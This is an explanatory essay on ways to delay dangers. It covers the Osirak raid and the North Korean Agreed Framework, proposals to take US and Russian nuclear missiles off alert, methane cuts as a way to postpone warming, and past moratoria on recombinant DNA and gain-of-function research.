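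Calling Israel's raid a success requires evidence that all three were likely and that Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb before 1991, or before whatever else might have stopped it. The raid can be called a failure only if there is evidence that Iraq would have started large-scale enrichment later, or not at all, without it. The Iraqi testimony and the timing of Jafar's release support failure more than success, but they do not show what Saddam would have done after a few frustrating years at Osirak.

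The 1991 war makes the raid even harder to judge. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Historians would then probably remember the raid as the event that provoked an Iraqi bomb. Israel could not have planned on the invasion, so the invasion is a poor reason to credit the raid with keeping Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

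The Agreed Framework left North Korea with far less plutonium by 2002 than it would otherwise have had, but it did not lead to dismantlement, so whether it succeeded depends on what it should have achieved. Critics argue that the oil and the promised reactors helped a hostile government survive while it tried another route to a bomb. To show that the deal was a mistake, they would have to show that a better option existed in 1994, such as pressure that would have brought down the government or a raid that would not have started a war. The deal's defenders say the mistake was ending it, because the United States gave up a verified freeze on plutonium over a uranium programme whose size it did not know. But North Korea might have built a uranium bomb even if the freeze had continued, and nobody knows when it would have done so.

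Comparison with other countries helps only a little. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it, which the Arms Control Association attributes to a lack of scientific capacity. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that an attack may persuade a country with little nuclear industry to give up, but may speed up the program of one that can already make its own bomb material. She counts only three limited attacks before 2011, in Norway, Iraq and Syria, and none hit a country that had reached that stage. The effect of agreements is also hard to judge, since a government that signs one may already have been more willing to wait.

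## Taking nuclear missiles off alert

De-alerting nuclear missiles means making reversible changes that lengthen the time needed to launch them. The United States and Russia have thousands of nuclear weapons and can fire some of them within minutes of an order. The hazard is a mistaken launch, above all one that a president orders because of a false alarm.

### The minutes between launch and impact

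A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis subtract the time American crews need to launch after the president gives the order, which is about two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for those on submarines. That leaves about 28 or 18 minutes for everything else if the missiles are to leave before the attack lands.

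Satellites and radars must first detect the launch. Crews in warning centres then judge whether the signals show a real attack and report up the chain of command, and senior commanders brief the president on the options and their consequences. Brown and Lewis cite a 2012 estimate by Global Zero, a disarmament group, that the president would have at most 12 minutes to decide. Launching missiles in response would take two minutes, which leaves about 16 for detection, assessment and the briefing. The time of impact is fixed, so any delay in these earlier steps leaves the president less time to decide.

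A submarine can fire from much closer. Estimates of the flight time for a missile launched near the coast usually run from 10 to 15 minutes. Simple ballistics gives about 12 minutes for 2,000 kilometres on the path that needs the least energy, and a flatter path would be faster. Launching the land-based missiles would take two of those 12 minutes, leaving 10 for everything else. If the warning and the briefing took 16 minutes, as they could in the longer timeline, the president would have no time to decide.

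The deadline matters most for missiles in silos, because the enemy knows where they are. Submarines hidden at sea can fire hours or days after an attack, if someone with authority survives and can reach them. As arsenals grew during the Cold War, planners came to worry more about losing their leaders and communications than about losing all their weapons. In response, the Soviet Union deployed a semi-automatic system called Perimeter in 1985. Missiles carrying radio equipment instead of warheads would fly above the destruction and broadcast the launch order to any surviving missiles. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to fire before the first explosion.

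### Launch on warning and false alarms

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* traces it to the fear of losing missiles in their silos. Both countries put several warheads on each silo-based missile and made their warheads accurate enough to destroy silos. One incoming warhead could then destroy six or ten others, so a side that waited might lose much of its force on the ground.

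Critics say that the United States has a policy of launching on warning, and US officials deny it. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, thinks the two sides talk past each other. The United States has long kept the ability to launch on warning, and it refuses to rule out doing so because the uncertainty complicates an attacker's plans. But it has not committed to launching on warning, and in 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen wrote that the country would not rely on it.

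Having the option to launch quickly can still push a leader towards using it. *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas, 2001), an analysis for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of US Strategic Command. Butler said that planners realised they could not destroy all their targets if the president waited, so they built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Russian statements conflict on how much Russia relied on launching quickly. In 1997 the incoming defence minister, Igor Sergeyev, said that two-thirds of the missile force's weapons were constantly ready and could launch within tens of seconds. The same year a Russian general told an American audience that his country relied mainly on mobile missiles that could survive an attack.

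US warning systems gave false readings in 1961, 1962, 1979 and 1980. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile from a US submarine. Norway had told the Russian authorities about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message on. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, and a few minutes later the military concluded that the rocket was harmless.

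Some people conclude from such cases that the safeguards work, others that the world has been lucky. Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, published by the Livermore weapons laboratory, agree with those who think the Russian system worked as it should in 1995. Karas thinks that a leader in calm times would probably doubt a warning and wait, because an attack out of nowhere is so unlikely. The same warning would be easier to believe in a crisis.

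### How much time each proposal would add

The mildest proposal is to take launch on warning out of the war plans. Commanders would plan and train to retaliate hours or days after an attack, and nobody would press the president for an answer in 12 minutes. But the missiles would stay as ready as before, so the change would add no physical delay, and a president could still reverse the policy in the middle of an alarm.

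Physical barriers prevent a quick launch even if a president wants one. Technicians could pin open a safety switch in each silo to cut the missile off from outside launch signals, or cover the silo with several metres of soil. Karas estimates that disabling a missile's power or guidance would delay a launch by hours, or days at most. American submarines are at a lower state of readiness on the way to their patrol areas, and he considers prolonging that state, which would add hours. He also considers keeping them out of range of Russia, which would add a day or more of sailing.

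Storing warheads apart from missiles gains the most time. Karas estimated that it would add hours to days for a single missile and weeks to months for tens or hundreds of them. Bruce Blair, the best-known advocate of de-alerting, thought reloading the whole US land-based force would take years, because the Air Force had few trained crews and little equipment for loading warheads.

A delay of a few hours may protect against a false alarm nearly as well as one of a few months, because if nothing has exploded within about half an hour of a reported missile launch, the report was almost certainly wrong. Longer delays would also give governments in a crisis time to gather information and negotiate, and give a government that lost control of a missile base time to retake it. Karas warns, however, that rebels who held both the stored warheads and the means to remount them could still use them. Moving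 warheads around the country to protect them from attack would also make them harder to guard against theft.

### The stand-downs of 1991

The two countries have taken nuclear weapons off alert on a large scale once. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush took all US strategic bombers off alert, including some that had been on 15-minute alert. Crews put the planes' bombs and cruise missiles into storage. Bush also took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, which the United States was due to destroy under START I, an arms treaty signed that July. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, responded on 5 October by taking heavy bombers and 503 land-based missiles off alert.

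Bailey and Barish describe how the Air Force disabled the Minuteman IIs. Crews removed the panels that enabled a launch from the control centres and, over a few days, installed safety switches. They later took out the warheads and missiles, and destroyed the last silo at the end of 1997.

Bush and Gorbachev made parallel promises without a treaty, and neither had to admit inspectors to verify them. Each relied on his own satellites and intelligence services to check the other's compliance. Inspectors could not check the destruction of missiles covered by START I until that treaty came into force in December 1994.

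Neither side raced to restore the weapons it had taken off alert, and US bombers were still off alert more than 20 years later. But both countries kept many other missiles on alert. Karas's figures for the late 1990s imply about 2,300 US warheads on alert and as many as 3,900 Russian ones, although he thought the number for Russian submarines was probably far too high.

Ford considers 1991 a weak precedent because the two governments mostly stood down weapons they no longer wanted. The bombers are a better test, since the United States kept them in service, but it could let them take longer to prepare because hundreds of its missiles remained on alert. No nuclear superpower has taken its whole arsenal off alert while intending to keep it.

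### The race to restore alert

Suppose two countries have stored all their warheads apart from their missiles, and a crisis begins. Whichever remounts its warheads first could, for some hours or days, attack an opponent that cannot retaliate. Neither may want a war, but each has reason to start remounting early in case the other does. Remounting as a precaution would be hard to distinguish from preparing to attack, so each side would frighten the other. Both might have been safer if they had kept their missiles on alert.

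Bailey and Barish add that a government might see this danger and decide not to put its missiles back on alert, leaving it without a usable deterrent when it most needed one. They also expect countries to compete to restore alert quickly, perhaps by taking less care over safety. Karas doubts that de-alerting would do much to prevent a mistaken launch in a crisis, because governments would probably put their missiles back on alert just when a false alarm was most dangerous.

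These arguments have influenced US governments. George W. Bush called for taking as many weapons as possible off high alert when he ran for president in 2000, and Barack Obama promised in 2007 to work with Russia on doing so, but neither did it. Obama's 2010 nuclear review concluded that an adversary might be tempted to attack before the United States had finished putting its weapons back on alert.

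Weapons are also easier to destroy when they are off alert. Karas assumed an attacker would need about two warheads for each silo, so destroying the 550 US silos of 1998 would have taken more than a thousand warheads. If the United States instead stored its missiles' warheads at a few central sites, he thought a few attacking warheads would probably be enough to keep the missiles out of action. Even a conventional attack might destroy a storage site, or the cranes and bulldozers needed to uncover the silos.

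Taking missiles off alert would have been riskier for Russia than for the United States. In the late 1990s Russia had only one or two missile submarines at sea and kept others ready to fire from port, where they were easy targets. Most of its mobile missiles were in garrison. Removing their warheads would have left Russia with little that could survive a surprise attack, while American submarines at sea would have been as safe as before. The two countries would also have restored alert at different speeds. Each SS-18 missile carried ten warheads, so Russia could have made many warheads usable by rearming only a few missiles. The United States could have put its bombers back on alert within days.

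Each side would also want proof that the other was not cheating, because a small hidden force could be decisive if everything else was disabled. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles*, silos would be the easiest to monitor. Monitoring mobile missiles could reveal their locations, and the same problem might make verification impossible for submarines.

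Verifying that missiles are off alert is difficult even when they are in silos. Karas points out that soil piled on a silo could be fake, and that a missile with a part missing might contain a hidden spare. Inspectors could examine a sample of missiles, and sensors could report whenever a silo door opened. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000) compares the cost and effectiveness of several ways to monitor the doors. For submarines, Karas suggests that one country could ask a particular boat to surface within a few hours so that observers could confirm it was out of range, which would expose only one submarine at a time.

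Defenders of the present forces also dispute that the missiles are on a "hair trigger". US Strategic Command says the phrase doesn't account for the safeguards. Two people have to open the safe that holds the launch codes, and the crews must then carry out a series of deliberate steps. General Eugene Habiger, who headed the command, visited Russian nuclear sites in 1997 and 1998 and called their security excellent. Bailey and Barish conclude that neither country's weapons can go off by accident or on an illegitimate order.

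These safeguards make it more likely that a launch order is genuine. But a president misled by a false alarm would give a genuine order, and the crews would carry it out correctly, so the safeguards do little about the main danger of launch on warning.

### Submarines and time to decide

Blair replies to those who fear a race to put missiles back on alert that winning it would gain nothing if the loser could still retaliate. In the late 1990s, US submarines on alert at sea carried about 630 warheads, which an attack on silos or storage sites could not have destroyed. If a few hundred surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, the United States could let Russia restore alert first without rushing to follow. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many surviving warheads deterrence requires, and people who think it requires more are less willing to wait.

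Relying on submarines also leaves Russia with a reason to launch on warning. Blair himself argues that American submarine missiles are the most compelling one, since they can destroy Russian silos, and it would remain if they stayed on alert to discourage a race. Keeping the submarines out of range would reduce the threat without making them easier to find. But Russia could not do the same with its own submarines, and Karas expected the United States to want some other concession in return.

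Karas tested the proposals against several criteria, including whether each country could verify the other's compliance, whether the weapons would survive an attack, and whether both countries could restore alert equally fast. He found none that convincingly met them all. He thought the same measures would work better on weapons already due for destruction, because nobody would need to put those back on alert. He allowed that delay might help in a crisis, since both countries could still restore alert and fight but would have time to consider whether the quarrel was worth it.

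He also favoured better warning. In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange data on missile launches, possibly through a joint centre. Brown and Lewis report that the centre never opened.

Ford is less concerned with how quickly missiles can be launched than with whether a leader feels forced to launch them quickly. A president who expects to have working communications and surviving weapons after an attack can afford to wait for proof. Ford would therefore strengthen command posts and communications, and improve missile defences. He thinks this would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch without weakening deterrence much. His argument is more convincing for communications than for missile defence. Karas notes that Russia might see even limited defences as the start of a larger system meant to stop its retaliation, and respond by keeping its largest missiles on alert for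 longer.

Brown and Lewis would start by changing the president's instructions to the military, which now require planners to provide for a prompt response. The president would instead require several options in which US forces wait days or longer before retaliating, and the forces would train for those options. Some weapons would stay on alert, particularly those on submarines, because a force that can survive an attack gives the president time to find out how large the attack was and who launched it.

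Their plan needs no treaty or inspections, and it leaves no disabled missiles that anyone could race to restore. Its weakness is that Russia could not see the change. Karas makes this objection to a similar change in submarine procedures, which he says would give the other side no further reason to lower its own alert. Russian commanders would still face American missiles that could leave their silos two minutes after an order. The plan could make a mistaken American launch less likely, but it would do little to prevent a mistaken Russian one.

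The Obama administration took a small step in this direction in 2013, when it told the Defense Department to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack while keeping the ability to do it.

### Alert postures in 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 2,100 warheads worldwide were on high-alert ballistic missiles in January 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles, now with one warhead each, so an attacker would probably use more warheads attacking them than it destroyed. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review kept the option of launching under attack but said the country did not rely on it.

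Russia still has several warheads on many of its silo-based missiles. Karas expected the START II treaty to remove them by 2007, but it never came into force. Under the nuclear doctrine that President Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, Russia might use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched against it.

For decades, China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, much as advocates of de-alerting recommend, but it is moving towards higher alert. It has built hundreds of new silos and put early-warning satellites into orbit, and the US Defense Department says in its annual reports that China is working towards a launch-on-warning posture. Any new arrangement between the United States and Russia would therefore leave out China's force, which is growing and becoming quicker to launch.

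In December 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for nuclear weapons to be kept at lower readiness. The United States, Britain and France voted against it. On 3 December 2026 the Assembly passed a broader Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Such resolutions do not oblige any country to change its alert posture.

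New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads but had never restricted how many could be on alert. Karas's schemes for checking that missiles were off alert were based on START I inspections, in which each country counted the warheads on a sample of the other's missiles. New START had similar inspections, but they stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. With the treaty expired, the two governments would have to negotiate a new right to inspect each other's missiles before either could confirm that the other had taken them off alert.

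## Cutting methane to slow warming

Global warming does its harm gradually, so gaining time means that the world reaches a given temperature later than it otherwise would. Methane, the main component of natural gas, also comes from livestock, rice fields, landfills and wetlands. It has caused about 0.6 °C of warming since pre-industrial times, second only to carbon dioxide, according to the United Nations report *Secretary-General's call to action on methane* (Logan, 2026). Governments could gain some years by cutting methane emissions, but climate scientists disagree about how useful those years would be.

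### Why methane acts quickly

Methane stays in the air for about a decade on average before a reactive molecule called the hydroxyl radical breaks it down. Roughly a tenth of the methane in the air disappears each year, however much there is, so if emissions stay constant, the concentration rises only until yearly losses equal yearly emissions. The amount in the air then stays at yearly emissions multiplied by the average lifetime. With emissions of 600 million tonnes a year from all sources and a lifetime of nine years, that is about 5,400 million tonnes.

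After a lasting cut, the amount falls towards a new level:

methane after t years = new level + (old level − new level) × e^(−t/lifetime)

People cause about 65 per cent of methane emissions, so cutting those emissions by 30 per cent would eventually leave about a fifth less methane in the air. About 63 per cent of this fall would happen within one atmospheric lifetime of methane, and 86 per cent within two. The temperature would respond more slowly, because the ocean takes time to adjust.

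Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so steady emissions keep raising the concentration. The resulting warming is roughly proportional to the total ever emitted, at about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts 2025 emissions at about 43 billion tonnes, a rate that adds 0.19 °C a decade. Halving those emissions would halve the rate of warming, but the warming would stop only when emissions reached about zero. A methane cut is thus close to the one-off reduction in the arithmetic of delay, while carbon dioxide determines how fast warming continues afterwards.

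Methane is the most important of the short-lived climate pollutants, which also include hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) and soot. HFCs are used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and the most common one lasts about 14 years in the air. Soot falls out of the air within days or weeks. It absorbs sunlight and darkens snow, but the fires that produce it also release particles that reflect sunlight, so cutting it has an uncertain effect on temperature. Down To Earth's *Pulling the emergency brake on warming* attributes about half of current warming to soot, which is far too high given the IPCC's central estimate of 0.1 °C or less.

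### The Global Methane Pledge

The United States and the European Union launched the Global Methane Pledge at the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow. Its members aim to cut global methane emissions from human activity by at least 30 per cent from 2020 levels by 2030. By mid-2026, 159 countries and the EU had joined. The pledge is voluntary and sets no national quotas, and China, India and Russia have not joined, according to LSE's *New study finds that tackling methane pollution would pay for itself* (2025). China emits about 60 million tonnes of methane a year, more than the United States and India combined, based on figures in Climate Analytics' *Rapid methane cuts can still help rescue 1.5°C* (2025).

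The *Global Methane Status Report 2025*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, assesses progress on the pledge. People emitted about 352 million tonnes of methane in 2020. UNEP expects emissions to rise 5 per cent to 369 million tonnes in 2030 under current laws. That is 14 million tonnes less than was forecast when countries negotiated the pledge, though mainly because natural gas production has grown more slowly than expected.

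If governments carried out all the plans they had submitted by June 2025, methane emissions in 2030 would be 8 per cent below the 2020 level. Using every available technical measure everywhere would cut them by 32 per cent, so the pledge can be met only if almost every country takes part. Nearly three-quarters of that reduction would come from the energy sector, for instance by repairing leaks, plugging old wells and draining gas from coal seams before mining. UNEP estimates that the measures would cost about $127 billion a year in total and avoid about 0.2 °C of warming by 2050.

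These totals depend on emissions that countries often underreport. Logan cites a study based on atmospheric measurements that found total methane emissions were 15 per cent higher than countries report to the UN, and emissions from oil and gas were 32 per cent higher. A government could therefore report that it had met a target while its leaks continued.

Satellites have made large leaks easier to find, and UNEP runs a system that alerts governments and companies to them. The share of alerts that received a response rose from 1 per cent in 2024 to 12 per cent in 2025. By November 2026, 13 countries were responding to at least 80 per cent of their alerts, and UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major sources, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). UNEP compares the total saving to taking 26 million cars off the road for a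 year, which is about 1.3 million tonnes of methane at the conversion rate it uses for the five latest cases. The full set of technical measures would save 131 million tonnes a year by 2030.

Fossil fuel operations still emitted more than 124 million tonnes of methane in 2025, and its concentration in the air rose again that year. The United States remained in the pledge in November 2025 but had weakened its own methane rules, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Global Effort to Curb Emissions of a Climate Pollutant Falls Short*.

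At the COP31 climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, formal negotiations struggled to reach consensus, while voluntary work on short-lived pollutants made more progress (Asianet Newsable's *COP31 Brings Fresh Momentum to Rapid Climate Action*). Báo Mới's *COP31 công bố các cam kết tài chính mới* reports that donors promised more than $480 million for cutting methane and other pollutants. That could pay for staff and project plans in poorer countries, but it is less than 0.5% of what UNEP estimates the measures would cost in one year.

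### Converting degrees to years

Dividing the avoided warming by the current rate of warming gives a rough delay in years. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity was warming the world by 0.27 °C a decade in 2025. At that rate, avoiding 0.2 °C gains about seven years. Their range for the rate is 0.2 to 0.4 °C a decade, so the gain could be five to ten years. The plans governments have submitted would avoid at most 0.06 °C, which would gain about two years.

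UNEP's 0.2 °C may be too high for 2050, since it is an average over 2040 to 2070. Im, Shindell and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Near‐Term Atmospheric Methane and Associated Temperature Response*, used a climate model that calculates the concentration of methane from its sources and sinks. With every technical measure in force, the modelled world was 0.13 °C cooler in 2046–2050 than under current laws, equal to about five years of warming. But the uncertainty was ±0.12 °C, so the gain could be from a few months to nine years. They ran each scenario only three times, and natural swings in temperature hid much of the effect. When only the pledge's present members made their cuts, the model gave nearly the same result, 0.11 ± 0.11 °C, although global emissions fell by only 10 per cent. The UN now gives a range of 0.1 to 0.2 °C, or four to seven years.

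The conversion also assumes that warming continues at today's rate. If falling carbon dioxide emissions slowed it to 0.1 °C a decade, the same 0.2 °C would equal 20 years of warming. If the methane cut made temperatures peak just below some dangerous level, the world would never reach that level, and a figure in years would understate the benefit.

The gain is much smaller for levels of warming that are close, because the cooling from methane cuts takes decades to build up. At the current rate, human-caused warming will reach 1.5 °C around 2030. IGCC, the project behind Forster and colleagues' figures, estimates that the carbon dioxide budget for staying within 1.5 °C will run out after about three years of current emissions. Even a large methane cut starting now could hardly postpone that by more than a year.

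The gain also lasts only while methane emissions stay low. If governments abandoned their measures, the warming would return over a few decades. It would return more gradually than after a sudden end to sunlight reflection, the proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper air.

### The Montreal Protocol and Arctic sea ice

Researchers have directly estimated how many years the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has delayed an effect of climate change. These chemicals, used as refrigerants and in spray cans, are also powerful greenhouse gases. In *The Montreal Protocol is delaying the occurrence of the first ice-free Arctic summer*, England and Polvani (2023) asked how much sooner the Arctic Ocean would lose its summer ice without the treaty.

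The researchers simulated the climate from 1985 to 2050 with and without the treaty, ten times each. In the runs without it, the concentration of the chemicals grew by 3.5 per cent a year. They counted the Arctic as ice-free in the first September with less than 1 million square kilometres of sea ice. The treaty delayed that date by almost 15 years on average with moderate emissions of other greenhouse gases, and by 7.4 years with very high emissions.

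By 2050 the world without the treaty was 0.5 °C warmer in the moderate case and 0.4 °C warmer in the high one. The delay differed more between the cases than the temperature did, because faster warming from other gases offsets the avoided warming sooner. This is also the main weakness in converting degrees to years. England and Polvani repeated the moderate case with the chemicals' warming effect but without the damage to the ozone layer, and the date of the first ice-free summer barely changed, so the delay came from avoided greenhouse warming.

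They used a single climate model, and nobody knows how fast the chemicals would have spread without the treaty. The 3.5 per cent is near the low end of published estimates of 3 to 7 per cent. They estimate that at 7 per cent, the Arctic would have been ice-free by about 2023.

The result shows that controlling gases other than carbon dioxide can gain a decade or more, but it is limited evidence about methane. Many of the banned chemicals stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, so most of the benefit came from stopping their growth early, and a later ban could not have recovered it quickly. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to HFCs, which replaced the older chemicals. England and Polvani cite an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100 but less than 0.05 °C by 2035, too late to affect the first ice-free summer.

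### The dispute over early methane cuts

The research institute IISD (2025) summarizes UNEP as arguing that cutting methane slows warming while "buying time for long-term decarbonization efforts". The physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert had rejected that idea in 2014, arguing that because methane leaves the air quickly, cutting it decades from now would lower the eventual peak in temperature almost as much as cutting it today. Carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime would keep warming the planet for centuries, so if governments let methane cuts replace even some of their carbon dioxide cuts, the world would end up permanently warmer.

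Niel Bowerman and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2013. They found that methane emissions in a given decade have a significant effect on peak warming only if carbon dioxide emissions are already falling. They accepted that cutting methane early could give people more time to adapt, but not that it would allow carbon dioxide cuts to be delayed.

Drew Shindell, Ilissa Ocko and others reply that peak temperature is a poor measure of the harm. People suffer from heat and crop failures before the peak, and fast warming gives farmers and ecosystems less time to adjust. Ocko and colleagues estimated in 2021 that promptly using all available measures to cut methane could slow warming over the following decades by about 30 per cent. Some of the damage from waiting, such as the extinction of species, would also remain after the methane had left the air.

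Methane also helps form ground-level ozone, which damages lungs and crops. UNEP estimates that the full set of measures would prevent more than 180,000 premature deaths a year by 2030 and save nearly 19 million tonnes of crops. At that rate, a 20-year delay would lead to 3.6 million more premature deaths, whatever happened to the peak temperature. Economists in the study LSE describes estimate that the benefits of global action, including avoided climate damage, are six times its cost.

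### Testing both arguments on one pathway

A simple calculation shows where the two sides conflict. It starts at 1.37 °C of warming in 2025 and includes only carbon dioxide and methane. Carbon dioxide adds 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes emitted. The warming avoided by a methane cut rises evenly to 0.2 °C over 25 years and then stays at that level. A cut that starts in 2030 takes full effect in 2055, the middle of the period UNEP used. In the main case, carbon dioxide emissions fall in a straight line from 43 billion tonnes a year in 2025 to zero in 2075.

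| Carbon dioxide emissions | Methane cut starts | Warming in 2050 | Highest warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to zero by 2075 | Never | 1.73 °C | 1.85 °C |
| Fall to zero by 2075 | 2030 | 1.57 °C | 1.65 °C |
| Fall to zero by 2075 | 2050 | 1.73 °C | 1.74 °C |
| Start falling in 2035, reach zero by 2085 | 2030 | 1.65 °C | 1.85 °C |
| Stay at 43 billion tonnes a year | 2030 | 1.69 °C | 2.62 °C, still rising |
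| Stay at 43 billion tonnes a year | 2050 | 1.85 °C | 2.62 °C, still rising |

If carbon dioxide emissions never fall, starting the methane cut in 2030 rather than 2050 makes no difference to the temperature in 2100, as Pierrehumbert and Bowerman would expect. The start date does affect when the world passes 2 °C, which happens in about 2058 with no methane cut, 2063 with the 2050 cut and 2068 with the 2030 cut. The 2030 cut therefore provides a one-time delay of ten years, after which warming continues at the same speed as before.

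If carbon dioxide emissions fall, starting to cut methane in 2050 instead of 2030 raises peak warming by 0.08 °C. Starting in 2040 raises it by less than 0.01 °C, because the cut still takes full effect before the peak. Early action on methane matters more if carbon dioxide emissions fall faster. If carbon dioxide emissions reached zero by 2050, waiting until then to start cutting methane would raise the peak by 0.12 °C. This agrees with Bowerman's finding, but it also means that a government serious about carbon dioxide has more reason to cut methane early.

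The early cut spares people a good deal of warming before the peak. The late cut catches up from the 2050s to the 2070s, and by then the accumulated difference is equivalent to 0.2 °C of extra warming for 20 years. In the 2030s the early cut slows warming by 0.08 °C a decade, which is 30 per cent of today's rate of 0.27 °C a decade and close to what Ocko and colleagues estimated. Peak temperature reflects none of these benefits, so Shindell and Ocko are right that it is too narrow a test on its own.

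If carbon dioxide emissions start falling ten years late, the extra decade adds 430 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 0.19 °C of warming, which cancels almost the whole benefit of the methane cut. This supports Pierrehumbert's warning. If carbon dioxide were cut on time and methane left until 2050, the world would be slightly warmer in 2050 but would be at 1.65 °C by 2075. With methane cut first and carbon dioxide ten years late, it would reach 1.85 °C and stay there.

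The temperatures in the table are probably too low because the calculation leaves out other greenhouse gases and the warming from countries cleaning up reflective air pollution, which Forster and colleagues name as one reason for the current high rate of warming. The differences between the rows are more reliable, although they scale with the 0.2 °C assumed for methane. If that figure is instead 0.13 °C, as in Im and colleagues, a delay of less than seven years in cutting carbon dioxide would cancel the benefit.

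Both sides want carbon dioxide emissions to fall, so it matters whether work on methane slows that down. It need not take much money, since UNEP's $127 billion a year is about 6 per cent of what the world spent on climate measures in 2023. Using less fossil fuel cuts both gases, and Climate Analytics estimates that it could deliver about 60 per cent of the methane cuts needed by 2030. Repairing leaks, however, makes gas cleaner without reducing how much people burn. Logan's report calls for both a market in "near-zero-methane fossil fuels" and a faster move away from fossil fuels, and gas producers could use that market to argue against the faster move.

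## Moratoria on hazardous biological research

The riskiest biological experiments take place in a few laboratories, and the scientists who run them or the agencies that fund them can agree to stop. Geneticists did so in 1974 and influenza researchers in 2012. The US government stopped paying for some virus research in 2014 and for a wider range of work in 2025. Since December 2024, scientists have urged one another never to create mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Only the 1974 moratorium led to rules that most of the field accepted.

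### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that bacteria carrying the new combinations might cause disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, those that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics and those that would give them DNA from animal viruses. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging potential risks because they had little data on actual ones.

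Their letter set no end date for the halt, which was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them. The letter asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early the next year.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the scientists concluded after four days, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The higher an experiment's estimated risk, the more secure the laboratory had to be and the less able the bacteria had to be to survive outside it. The scientists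 wanted the most dangerous experiments to wait.

NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. The halt lasted seven months if it ended at Asilomar, or two years if it ended with the guidelines. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, as the feared hazards did not appear, but the guidelines remain in force. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy covering all biohazards. Asilomar has become a model for proposals to pause other technologies, including AI.

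### The influenza pause of 2012

In 2011 the public learned that two laboratories had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in the United States. Critics warned that an escaped virus might start a deadly pandemic, according to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013).

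In January 2012 about 40 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in their efforts to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. According to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*, they wanted to explain the benefits and safety of their work to the public and give governments and funders a chance to review their policies.

The H5N1 flu researchers' self-imposed pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the US government issued its first general policy on research that others could misuse. Government advisers had asked the journals to leave details out of the two disputed papers but then changed their minds. MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* notes that both papers appeared during the pause.

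On 23 January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over. They wrote that they had met its aims in some countries and were close to doing so in others, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*. The United States was among the countries still undecided, and KFF's *Voluntary Moratorium On H5N1 Research Ends; Fate Of U.S.-Funded Research Unknown* reports that nobody yet knew what would happen to US-funded research. A month later the US health department introduced a special review of proposals for such research.

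The pause delayed only the follow-up experiments and did little to reduce the danger that had prompted it. The altered viruses already existed, and the two teams' methods were public by the end of the year.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In 2014 several US government laboratories mishandled dangerous microbes, and in one incident dozens of staff may have come into contact with live anthrax. On 17 October the government stopped funding a category of "gain-of-function" research, experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* limits the pause to work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten.

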